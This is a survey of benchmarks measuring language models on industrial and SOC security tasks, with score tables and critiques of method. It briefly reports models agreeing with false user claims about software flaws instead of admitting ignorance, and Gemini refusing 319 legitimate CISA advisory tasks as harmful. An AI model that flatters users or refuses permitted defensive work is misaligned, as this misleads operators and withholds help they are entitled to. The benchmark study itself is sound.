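*SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), whose team overlaps with CTIBench's, relied on the catalogues. Its tasks test extraction (recalling facts), understanding (judging statements about a document) and reasoning (drawing a conclusion or calculating). GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Postgraduate students in computer security checked them, and the team removed 97 questions and corrected 35.

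The extraction group has 2,036 multiple-choice questions in two sets. One set uses ATT&CK's industrial techniques and mitigations. One of its questions asks why an attacker would set up a "rogue master", a fake version of the station that controls other devices. The keyed answer is to send legitimate control messages, and only ChatGPT-4 chose it. Bhusal and colleagues suspect that the word "legitimate" led the other models to reject this answer. Some questions are much easier. One asks which technique is countered by restricting registry permissions, and only one option mentions the registry.

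The other extraction set uses CWE's list of weaknesses relevant to industrial systems. Many of these weaknesses also occur in other systems. For example, one question is about bypassing the password on a hard drive, which could be in an office laptop as easily as in a control room.

For the understanding group, the team wrote 466 statements about software flaws published in 2024. Each model first judges whether each statement is true, given the flaw's official record. All seven models accepted a false statement that a flaw in PyMySQL, a database library, comes from how it handles JSON values. According to the record, the flaw comes from how it handles JSON keys. Each model then judges the same statements without the records. The right answer is now "X", for "don't know", because the flaws were too recent for any of the models to have learned about them in training.

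The first set in the reasoning group uses 1,000 CISA security advisories on industrial products. The model reads each advisory's technical description and writes a one-sentence risk evaluation. For an advisory on LAquis SCADA, a program for supervising industrial equipment, the expected answer is that an attacker could read and write files outside their own directory. The second set gives the model 100 CVSS vectors and asks it to calculate the scores.

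Only the ATT&CK questions and the CISA advisories are clearly about industrial systems. The CWE questions mix industrial and non-industrial material. The 2024 flaws come from all kinds of software, including PyMySQL and the PAN-OS firewall system, and the CVSS formula is the same for every product.

The team tested seven models:

| Model | ATT&CK questions (%) | CWE questions (%) | Flaw statements, with record (%) | Same statements, no record: "don't know" (%) | Risk sentence (ROUGE-L, 0 to 1) | CVSS calculation (points off) |
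|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 89 | 90 | 88 | 88 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 83 | 84 | 78 | 8 | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 86 | 88 | 84 | 87 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86 | 90 | 85 | 27 | 0.51 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 84 | 83 | 56 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 | 80 | 64 | 57 | 0.42 | 1.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81 | 83 | 80 | 69 | 0.39 | 1.63 |

The risk-sentence scores are weak evidence of whether the models understood the risk. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The expected LAquis sentence has 19 words, and the first ten are a standard opening that the prompt also supplies. A model that copied the opening and then wrongly wrote "crash the device" would score about 0.6, which is higher than any model's average.

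SECURE uses the statements without records to measure unreliable answers. ChatGPT-3.5 answered that it didn't know only 8% of the time. Llama 3 70B did so 27% of the time, half as often as the 8B version, although it was better at every other task. In most of the errors, the model agreed with the statement. These models therefore tended to confirm whatever the user suggested about a flaw they had no information on, which is dangerous when a plant operator relies on them for advice.

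A model that always answered "don't know" would score 100% on this measure, so the result is meaningful only alongside the score with records, where ChatGPT-4 also did well. The measure is also out of date, because a model trained in 2025 may know these flaws and would lose marks for answering correctly.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3 70B how confident they were in their answers to the CWE questions. Answers given with low confidence were wrong more often. But ChatGPT-4 was consistently more confident than Llama, so a team would need a different cutoff for each model when deciding which answers to check. Asking for an explanation cut ChatGPT-4's average error on the CVSS calculations by 21%, but answers to that task could take up to 35 times as long.

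Gemini refused 319 of the 1,000 advisory tasks as potentially harmful, although CISA publishes those advisories to help defenders. When Llama 3 8B could search documents from MITRE, CWE and CVE, its ATT&CK score rose from 82% to 87%, but its score on the flaw statements fell from 83% to 61%, possibly because the search returned the wrong passages.

Seven PhD students and seven security professionals answered a sample of 75 questions. They averaged 77% on ATT&CK, 78% on CWE and 68% on the flaw statements with records, well below ChatGPT-4. The students (77% overall) did better than the professionals (72%). With groups this small the difference could be chance, but job experience didn't give the professionals much of an advantage. ChatGPT-4's higher scores are not good evidence that it was a better analyst than the people tested.

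Newer models have little room left to improve on SECURE. *RedSage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 92% on ATT&CK, 93% on CWE and 89% on the flaw statements, between one and four points above ChatGPT-4. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 94% on ATT&CK, although its prompt included five worked examples and GPT-5's had none. SECURE is also one of the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited for scoring faults, another reason not to read much into small gaps.

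### CyberCertBench's exam questions

For *CyberCertBench*, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology collected 437 practice questions for professional exams from websites where people share them. Of these, 341 cover ordinary networks, with 200 for certificates from Cisco, which makes network equipment, and 141 on products from the security company Fortinet. The other 96 (22%) cover industrial systems, with 43 from a Fortinet exam on industrial control and 53 on ISA/IEC 62443. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) describes this series of standards as the international benchmark for securing industrial automation, with separate parts on policies, whole systems and individual components.

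The researchers tested 45 models and compared them with a pass mark of 80%, which they call a human expert baseline. No people took the test, and a pass mark is the least that an examiner will accept, so it is a rough stand-in for an expert's score. The table shows six of the models, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Cisco | Fortinet products | Fortinet industrial | ISA/IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
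| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 51.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 59.6 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.5 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 61.7 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 53.2 | 88.4 | 69.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the 45 models to pass on ISA/IEC 62443. The researchers conclude that models lack the formal knowledge they would need in safety-critical plants. That may be true, but 53 questions are weak evidence for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 43 right and Kimi K2 got 41, and a score of around 75% on so few questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. It is more informative that GPT-5 answered only two more of these questions correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and far weaker model. Either the facts are rare in training data or some of the answer keys are wrong, despite the researchers'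 manual check.

The hardest questions for ISA/IEC 62443 are about its own terms and procedures, such as which activities belong to the "assess" phase of a system's life. The Fortinet industrial set is easier and less specialised. Some of its questions are about general networking, and at least two of three small models answered 29 of its 43 questions correctly. Models did worst on Fortinet's ordinary office products, where no model scored above 62.4%. The difficulty therefore comes from details that appear mainly in one vendor's manuals or in a formal standard, both of which are common in industrial plants, rather than from the industrial subject matter itself.

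For copyright reasons, the researchers share the full questions only with qualified researchers who request them. This restriction offers little protection against contamination, since the questions were already on public websites.

### CritBench's digital substation

CritBench gives agents 81 tasks to test whether they can navigate a substation's files and devices, which an exam can't show. Keppler, who also worked on CyberCertBench, ran the tests with two colleagues. The agents have either general command-line tools or additional tools that handle the industrial protocols.

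Thirty tasks use configuration files from real hardware. The files describe a substation's devices and how they are connected. An agent might count a relay's overcurrent functions, find a device that bridges two separate networks, or compare two versions of a file to spot equipment that someone added without documenting it.

Another 30 use recorded network traffic. In one, a device sends measurements without synchronising its clock. The agent has to identify the device and then find it in a different recording, where it uses another protocol. This requires knowing how the parts of IEC 61850 fit together.

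The last 21 tasks involve live, simulated devices. In some, the agent only has to list what a device contains. In others, it attacks a device by trying to change its state or settings. A separate program checks whether the change happened, so the agent can't get credit for claiming success.

Keppler and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent, without and then with the specialised tools:

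| Model | Configuration files | Network traffic | Live devices | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 60.1 → 98.1 | 82.5 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.5 → 96.9 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 25.5 → 82.4 | 69.8 → 89.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 31.2 → 82.6 | 67.9 → 89.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 48.3 → 76.6 | 69.9 → 86.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 39.9 → 57.2 | 36.3 → 56.5 |

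The tools made the biggest difference on live devices, where GPT-5.1's score rose from 60% to 98%. Without them, agents often guessed at commands or tried to write to read-only values. Much of the difficulty apparently came from using the protocol rather than knowing what to do. A utility that wants to use a model for defence might therefore gain more from building good tools than from switching models. GPT-5 nano is an exception, since it solved only a third of the traffic tasks even with the tools.

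The file and traffic tasks are fairly good evidence of defensive ability, because an investigator has to know which relay sent a signal and whether somebody has altered a configuration. The better models can work this out cheaply; GPT-5.1's median run cost three cents. The attack tasks are weaker evidence because they show only that a model can operate a device. That skill could help it check a relay's settings after an incident, but the model might still not recognise someone else's attack or know when touching the device is unsafe.

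Even the defensive tasks specify what the agent should look for. None of them includes a day of mostly normal traffic in which the agent must decide whether anything is wrong, so CritBench can't provide a false-alarm rate. The live devices are also software imitations, and a real relay with its manufacturer's firmware may behave differently.

### Alerts from a plant

No public benchmark appears to compare language models on triaging alerts from industrial plants. Existing triage tests use other material. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* takes its alerts from two general network datasets, and Kampourakis and colleagues class one of them, CIC-IDS2017, as having no industrial content. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) has models search a SIEM for evidence about each alert, as an analyst in an ordinary SOC would. A newer industrial benchmark, *PLCBench* (2026), is about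 attack and tests whether agents can turn access to a plant's controllers into lasting physical effects.

The closest published work, *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), tests a single model, GPT-4o, on sorting Modbus messages into "normal" and "critical". GPT-4o received each message as a short string giving its direction, command type, the unit it concerned, its approximate length, the time since the previous message and any error. It was right about 98% of the time on two public datasets, roughly as good as conventional detectors trained on the same data.

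This is promising for a first filter, but triage requires much more. Kong and colleagues labelled all traffic during an attack as critical, so the score partly reflects how well the model recognises an attack period rather than whether it can pick out the harmful command. The strings also omit the sender and the state of the plant, so commands from a maintenance engineer and an intruder could produce the same string. An analyst would tell them apart by checking the maintenance schedule and the process readings, but no public benchmark appears to give a model both.

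## Tests that supply the evidence, from malware logs to threat reports

Quizzes on ATT&CK or industrial standards mostly measure recall. Several newer tests are closer to real analysis because they require the model to interpret material an analyst would work from, such as a malware log or a full threat report.

### CyberSOCEval's logs and reports

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, published two open sets of multiple-choice questions. The team comes from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike.

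The malware set has 609 questions. The researchers ran public malware samples in CrowdStrike's sandbox, on a Windows 7 machine, and recorded what each sample did, including the processes it started and the files it created. The samples include ransomware, programs that steal passwords, a family of remote-access tools called Remcos, and two kinds of malware that disable or evade security software. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B then wrote questions about each log, in the role of an experienced analyst interviewing job candidates. A second model removed invalid questions, and security experts checked and edited the rest.

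The other set has 588 questions on 45 threat reports from CrowdStrike and three US agencies. For some of these questions, a model listed the relationships in a report, such as which group uses which malware against which flaw, then wrote a question that requires connecting several of them. The model that checked the questions was instructed to reject any whose answer appears directly in the report. The models under test receive each report as page images.

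Many questions have more than one right answer, and a model gets credit only if it selects every right option and no wrong ones. Deason and colleagues chose to allow several right answers because this makes lucky guesses rarer while still letting a program do the marking. Of the 588 questions on threat reports, 201 have one right answer, 256 have two and 131 have three or more.

Suppose a question has six options and the right answer is B and E. A guesser first picks at random how many options to select, from one to six, and then picks that many options at random. The chance of choosing to select two is 1/6. Six options make 15 possible pairs, so the chance of getting the right pair is:

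1/6 × 1/15 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

If only one option is right, the chance is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or 2.8%. The average chance over the whole set is about 1.7%. For the malware questions, Deason and colleagues assume nine options, which gives 36 possible pairs. The chance of guessing an answer with two correct options is then 1/324, and the average over the set is about 0.6%.

A guesser can do better by always selecting a single option. This fails on every question with several right answers, but it gets one in nine of the single-answer malware questions, or 4.3% of the set. On the threat reports, where 201 of the 588 questions have one right answer among six options, it gets 5.7%. Deason and colleagues give a maximum of 2.9% for the threat reports because they considered only a guesser who always selects two options. The models they tested scored far above even the higher baselines.

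Those models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, answered between 23% and 34% of the malware questions correctly, and between 43% and 53% of the threat-report questions. The malware figures come from a version of the paper corrected after a Microsoft team found a bug in the benchmark's code. The paper's summary table still gives 15% to 28%, probably from before the correction, so quoted scores may differ.

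Exact-match scoring gives models lower scores than partial credit would. If the right answer is B, C and E, a model that selects B and C gets no credit. Deason and colleagues therefore also report the Jaccard score, which divides the number of options that appear in both the model's answer and the right answer by the number that appear in either. The model in this example would score 2/3.

Newer and larger models tended to do better, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, didn't have the large lead they have in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers haven't trained them to reason about security. This comparison is between different models, though, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *CT0* (2026), which describes a system for security tasks, comes closer. On 478 of the malware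 questions, the system's score rose from 20.7% to 25.7% when it could think for a limited time before answering, a modest gain that required a second call to the model.

All the models did better on threat reports when given the extracted text instead of page images, typically by five to ten points. Giving them both worked about as well as text alone, and sometimes slightly worse. One question depends on a screenshot of a tweet with malicious QR codes. All six models got it right from the images, but only o3 did from the text. With both, three got it right, so the other three apparently relied on the text and overlooked the screenshot.

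Shortening the malware logs made little difference to scores. When Deason and colleagues cut the logs to the fields they considered most important, no model's score changed by a statistically significant amount. *CT0* lost less than a point when a first stage discarded half the fields. But the fields that Deason and colleagues kept include the sandbox's own verdict, the name of the malware family and a list of ATT&CK techniques, so another program has already interpreted much of the evidence. An analyst who starts from raw telemetry has less help.

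Llama models generated the questions, which may favour other Llama models. Deason and colleagues also finished their tests before they could include GPT-5 or Claude 4, and there seem to be no published scores for more recent leading models. The later results are for small or specialised models. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B answered 6% of the threat-report questions correctly, with a Jaccard score of 10%. Picking one option at random for each question would score about 6% and 17%, so Qwen3-4B did no better than chance and probably gave many unusable answers. CyberPal-2.0-4B, a security model of the same size, got 19% exactly right and had a Jaccard score of 52%, so many of its answers were partly right.

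### Rating how serious a threat is

*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2025) tested whether models can judge how serious a threat is from a description and a list of its traces. The data come from MISP, a platform where organisations share threat intelligence. Each MISP "event" groups related information, such as internet addresses, malware names and analysts' comments, and its contributor rates the threat as high, medium or low. This rating is broader than a CVSS score, which covers a single software flaw. Sophos, a security company, had already tested models on rating severity in 2024, but on private data.

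The researchers downloaded 2,005 events from two public feeds in August 2025. They removed 73 without a usable rating and 310 that were too long for the models, which left 1,136 for training and 486 for testing. Of the test events, 332 are rated low, 107 medium and 47 high.

A program that always answers "low" is therefore right 68.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues mainly use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three ratings. The program's F1 is 0.81 for "low" and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.27.

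None of the ten open models that they tested came close to 68.3% accuracy without extra training, and only two had a macro-F1 above 0.27. The researchers then trained five of them further on 333 events, with equal numbers of each rating. These are the results when the models received the events as plain text:

| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Macro-F1 before | Accuracy after training (%) | Macro-F1 after |
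|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5 | 0.267 | 70.4 | 0.574 |
| Command-R+ (111B) | 31.7 | 0.313 | 69.8 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 0.277 | 67.5 | 0.520 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.8 | 0.213 | 66.9 | 0.501 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.5 | 0.059 | 50.4 | 0.409 |
| Always "low" | 68.3 | 0.271 | – | – |

The untrained models usually rated threats too highly, much as the models in CTIBench overestimated the severity of software flaws, so a team that used them to set priorities would have too many items marked urgent. After training, the best model was only two points more accurate than the program that always answers "low", but unlike that program, it could recognise some of the serious threats. When the researchers instead trained models on all 1,136 events, the models answered "low" more than 90% of the time.

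Formatting affected the results too. Before training, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.5% when it received events as JSON, a structured data format, and 20.8% when it received the same information as plain text. After training, its listed accuracy with JSON is 84.6%, but its listed macro-F1 is only 0.305. The two figures can't both be right for the same 486 events, because a model that accurate would have to classify at least 79 of the medium and high threats correctly, which would raise its macro-F1 above 0.5. The researchers may have left unreadable answers out of one of the calculations.

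The ratings come from experts at different organisations, and Wang and colleagues call the judgement inherently subjective. They don't report how often two experts would agree on the same event, so nobody knows how high a score is possible. They conclude that the models aren't ready for practical use. That conclusion is fair for the models they tested, but the study includes none of the leading commercial ones.

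### CyberThreat-Eval and the work of a threat researcher

Analysts at Microsoft read public articles about attacks and turn them into reports for customers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on three stages of this work, with answers from the company's own experts.

In the first stage, triage, the model reads 488 articles, or short descriptions of them, and decides which contain enough information to pursue. It then gives each accepted article a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5, based on the kind of threat and its target. For example, a phishing campaign gets a 2 if it targets one company and a 1 if it targets a whole country. Almost any threat to industrial control systems gets a 1.

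In the second stage, called deep search, the model starts from one of 55 articles and looks for web pages that add to it. A model judge compares each page with the original article and decides whether the page contains anything new.

In the drafting stage, the model extracts indicators of compromise and ATT&CK techniques, then writes about the group behind the attack and the attack's root cause. GPT-4o rates these texts from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. Chen and colleagues revised GPT-4o's instructions over two rounds with human experts, using about 100 articles, until GPT-4o and the experts agreed more than 95% of the time.

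They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models that they had trained further on Microsoft's security data. The triage figures below are for the short descriptions:

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, trained further | GPT-4o mini, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: precision (%) | 36 | 40 | 34 | 35 |
| Triage: recall (%) | 99 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| Priority exactly right (%) | 57 | 55 | 60 | 59 |
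| Deep search: useful pages per article | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Indicators: precision (%) | 82 | 85 | 88 | 69 |
| Techniques: precision (%) | 28 | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| Techniques: recall (%) | 23 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Text on the attacker: accuracy (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Text on the root cause: accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The triage percentages fit a test in which the experts accepted 99 articles and GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of those 99. If the test used all 488 articles, GPT-4o would have filtered out 215, only one of which the analysts wanted. That is useful as a first filter, although nearly two-thirds of the remaining articles are still irrelevant. When GPT-4o was given the full articles, it missed none of the 99 but accepted 326, apparently because the extra text gave it more reasons to accept an article.

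The models did worst on ATT&CK techniques. GPT-4o's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.64 for ChatGPT-4 on CTIBench's short malware descriptions. The two tests differ in several ways, including their prompts, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much harder full articles are. But the CTIBench score was a poor guide to how well a model labels the articles Microsoft's analysts read.

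Some of the errors could mislead an investigation. One model presented the identifier of a software update as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Another gave technique T1556.004 the name of a different technique. Other answers were correct but too brief. A model described the group WIRTE in a single phrase linking it to Hamas, while the experts wanted its history, usual targets and methods.

The models with extra training found far fewer useful pages in the deep search. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models already had more information about the incidents, but the training may instead have made them less likely to search. The bar for a useful page is also low, because any new fact counts and nobody checks whether it is true or would help the analyst.

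One column of results may be a mistaken copy of another. The scores for o3-mini and the further-trained GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 on all six criteria for describing the attacker, and two models are very unlikely to match that closely. The claim that extra training improved GPT-4o's descriptions of attackers depends on those figures.

Microsoft's analysts use the models as part of a system that checks indicators against outside databases such as VirusTotal and gives experts a draft to correct. Chen and colleagues write that this raised the precision of the indicators by 26 percentage points, but the gains in their own results are only two to five points. In one example they give, the system found that many routers from the company MikroTik came with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which the analyst had missed despite reading several articles.

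Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, use CyberThreat-Eval to challenge the results of multiple-choice tests. On CyberMetric, one such test, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. They call the model's apparent advantage a product of the test's design, because GPT-4o did poorly on parts of CyberThreat-Eval's realistic workflow. The contrast is persuasive for GPT-4o, but CyberThreat-Eval gives no scores for human analysts on the same tasks, and the newest model tested dates from early 2025.

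### CTI-REALM, from a report to a detection rule

A SIEM can raise alerts for an attack described in a threat report only after someone turns the description into a detection rule. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do this. The Microsoft team based the test on 37 public reports and detection references. They staged the attacks on real machines and cloud services and collected one to three days of telemetry, which also includes harmless activity.

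Of the 50 tasks, 25 concern Linux computers, 17 concern Azure Kubernetes Service (a Microsoft system for running software in containers) and eight concern Microsoft's Azure cloud. One of the easier tasks is to write a rule that detects people using the Linux command "at" to schedule a program for later, which attackers do to keep access to a machine.

The agent first searches the library for a relevant report, then looks up the ATT&CK technique, in this case T1053. It examines the 12 available log tables and finds the one that records which programs ran. Next it writes a query in KQL, Microsoft's query language, runs it on the telemetry and revises it. Finally it submits a working query, its results and a rule in Sigma, a format that works across security products. It may exchange up to 70 messages.

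Chakraborty and colleagues score the intermediate steps as well as the result:

| Step | How they score it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a relevant report | Model judge | 0.125 |
| Naming the ATT&CK techniques | Jaccard score against the key | 0.075 |
| Choosing the log tables | Jaccard score against the key | 0.100 |
| Testing queries | Full marks for at least two successful queries | 0.050 |
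| Final query and Sigma rule | F1 for the query, model judge for the rule | 0.650 |

A program scores the query by comparing each row the query returns with patterns in the answer key. In a task about stealing clipboard data, for example, a row counts as correct only if it shows a command shell starting one of three clipboard programs. A query that returns every program on the machine would lose marks for precision.

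Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score of the 16 configurations in the paper, which include some models at several levels of reasoning effort. These are eight of them:

| Model | Total (out of 1) | Intermediate steps (out of 0.35) | Final query and rule (out of 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.266 | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.287 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
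| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.235 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.226 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 0.513 | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.451 | 0.188 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.225 |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise that Claude models took the top three places. But on the final query and rule, GPT-5 equalled Opus 4.5 and beat Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's overall lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from the intermediate steps, and about half of it comes from the marks for running two successful queries. An agent whose first query works gets none of those marks if it stops there. A SOC that cares only about the finished rule should use the last column, where Opus 4.6 still leads but got only 57% of the available points.

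The average score was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 on cloud tasks. All eight cloud tasks are difficult attacks with several stages, while many of the Linux ones involve a single command, so the lower cloud score doesn't show that cloud logs are inherently harder. In one cloud task, the agent has to connect the creation of a restricted administrative group with the later addition of members.

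More reasoning didn't help here either. All three GPT-5 generations scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect overthinking, but the gaps are between 0.01 and 0.02, smaller than the standard error of each score.

CTI-REALM also tested agents without the tools for reading threat reports. The total scores of five models fell by 0.08 to 0.15, but much of that loss was automatic because an agent without reports gets zero for finding one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the final query and rule fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. This is probably because each task already describes the behaviour to detect. CTI-REALM is therefore better evidence of skill at writing detection rules than at reading threat intelligence.

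Notes written by human experts raised the score of GPT-5 mini, a weaker model, from 0.371 to 0.432 on a 25-task version of the test. The notes contained a suggested workflow, query tips and templates. A team could write such notes once and use them with a cheaper model.

GPT-5 mini also acts as the judge. *CTI-REALM*, the Inspect Evals page for the benchmark's reference code, compares the judge's scores with human scores on 20 tasks. The correlation was strong for Sigma rules (0.87) but moderate for the use of reports (0.48), where the judge gave lower scores than the humans did. The use of reports counts for only an eighth of the total score.

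Scores have since risen. Microsoft's blog post on the benchmark, *CTI-REALM*, reports scores between 0.624 and 0.685 for the top three models. It mentions a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which probably got the 0.685. In July 2026, *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reported 72.1% for a system that coordinates several models. The announcement calls this a "success rate", although CTI-REALM gives partial credit, and it doesn't describe the test setup. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to train models, and its answer key is public, so later scores carry the same risk of contamination as those on CTIBench.

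### What happens before and after the question

CTI-REALM requires the agent to search telemetry, but the task specifies what to look for. CyberSOCEval requires no searching because the log or report is included with the question. In a SOC, an analyst may begin with one strange login and have to work out which of dozens of log tables to open. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* distinguishes tests that supply the relevant material from those that require a model to retrieve it through the SIEM. ExCyTIn-Bench, another Microsoft test, also requires the model to search the logs.

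These tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. Every log in CyberSOCEval comes from known malware, and every task in CTI-REALM has an attack to find, so the correct answer is never that nothing is wrong. A model that labels everything an attack could do well on both and still flood a SOC with false alerts. CyberThreat-Eval does include material that the model should reject, and the models accepted far too much of it.

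The supplied evidence is also usually complete enough to answer the question. Real telemetry may lack the one record an analyst needs. None of the four tests measures whether a model can notice such a gap and decide whether to keep looking or admit that the cause is unknown.

The tests also leave out most of what an analyst knows about the organisation. Deason and colleagues want to add a test of triage and incident response, but they expect this to be difficult because analysts may reasonably disagree about which threat to handle first, and the test would need a realistic description of the business the model is meant to protect. They warn that CyberSOCEval scores don't predict accuracy in a particular SOC, and expect organisations to keep building private tests from their own data.

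## Tests in which the model searches incident logs to answer questions

Three open benchmarks give an agent questions about an attack and a store of telemetry to search for the answers. A fourth, AuditBench, has models read stretches of log from beginning to end, which helps distinguish difficulty searching logs from difficulty interpreting them.

### Questions from a graph of alerts

Microsoft (2025) released ExCyTIn-Bench as an open-source tool in October 2025. Its data come from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate security products. The company has its own tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud, with simulated staff activity and working security monitors. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) describes eight attacks staged there, all modelled on real ones, including a ransomware campaign, fraud through hijacked email accounts,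 and an attack on the company's SAP financial software. The logs fill 57 tables, with separate ones for sign-ins and emails, for example, and the widest has 139 columns.

The monitors raised between 157 and 2,770 alerts per attack. Each alert lists the entities involved, such as a user account, a computer or a file. Wu and colleagues built a graph linking each alert to the entities it lists. An investigator can get from one alert to another through an entity listed in both.

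To make a question, a program picks two alerts. It takes two entities attached to the first alert and one attached to the second, choosing those farthest from the other alert so that the path between them is long. A language model then writes a question that gives the first alert and its entities as background and asks for the second alert's entity. Suppose one alert is for a strange login to a clerk's account, and a later alert is for a malicious file that the same account opened. The question might describe the login and ask for the name of the file.

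The shortest path through the graph becomes the reference solution, which a model writes out as a series of steps. The team had first tried showing a model all the details of an incident and asking it to write questions. Those questions were generic, and some had no single answer or asked for general security knowledge that wasn't in the logs. The graph yielded 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set.

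### One question and its partial credit

The agent gets the question but no description of the tables. At each turn it either submits its answer or sends a query in SQL, a standard database language. It has up to 25 turns, and the database cuts off long results.

In one question, the model must find an account's security identifier (SID), the code Windows uses to recognise the account. The reference solution has two steps: find the user's ID, then use it to look up the SID. GPT-4o took a longer route. It found the user ID in the sign-in logs, searched two email tables for a message's identifier, and used that identifier to find the SID. It worked out what the tables contained as it went, and rewrote queries that returned errors or no results. Its answer was correct, so it was not penalised for the longer route.

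A right answer earns a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, a judge checks whether it contains the results of any earlier steps in the reference solution. For a solution with *n* steps, the partial reward is:

reward = 0.4 × c(n−1) + 0.4² × c(n−2) + … + 0.4ⁿ⁻¹ × c(1)

Here c(i) is 1 if the submitted answer contains the result of step i, and 0 if it doesn't. In a four-step solution, the third step is worth 0.4, the second 0.16 and the first 0.064, so an agent that reports all three but misses the final answer gets 0.624. In the SID question, an agent that submitted only the user ID would get 0.4.

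This formula rewards progress only along the reference path. If GPT-4o had stopped after finding the email message, it would have received no credit for it, even though the message led to the SID. The judge also scores only the submitted answer, so an agent that found the user ID but left it out gets no credit. An agent that lists everything it found may earn some credit by luck.

### Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench

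The first version of the paper, in 2025, covered 13 models with an average reward of 0.249. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 0.368. Wu and colleagues have since added newer models, and Claude Opus 4.5 now leads with 0.606. The table shows the averages for eight models, along with their results on three of the attacks:

| Model | All 589 questions | Human-operated intrusion | Email account takeover | SAP attack |
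|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.290 | 0.324 | 0.421 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 | 0.273 | 0.491 | 0.166 |
| o4-mini | 0.368 | 0.362 | 0.568 | 0.269 |
| o3 | 0.456 | 0.443 | 0.632 | 0.379 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 | 0.481 | 0.632 | 0.322 |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 0.582 | 0.506 | 0.779 | 0.568 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.491 | 0.825 | 0.545 |

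Opus 4.5 answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly, and probably fewer, because partial credit counts towards the average. Its lead over GPT-5.1 could be chance, since each average has a margin of error of up to 0.04. The rise in scores since the first version is far too large to be chance. Wu and colleagues consider it genuine progress because the questions were too new to be in any model's training data. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but the questions have now been public for more than a year. Both leading models date from late 2025, so current ones may well do better.

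Much of the difficulty is in querying the database. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated with the reward at 0.86. A model that writes poor SQL will therefore seem bad at investigating, but it might do better if a team gave it a description of the tables.

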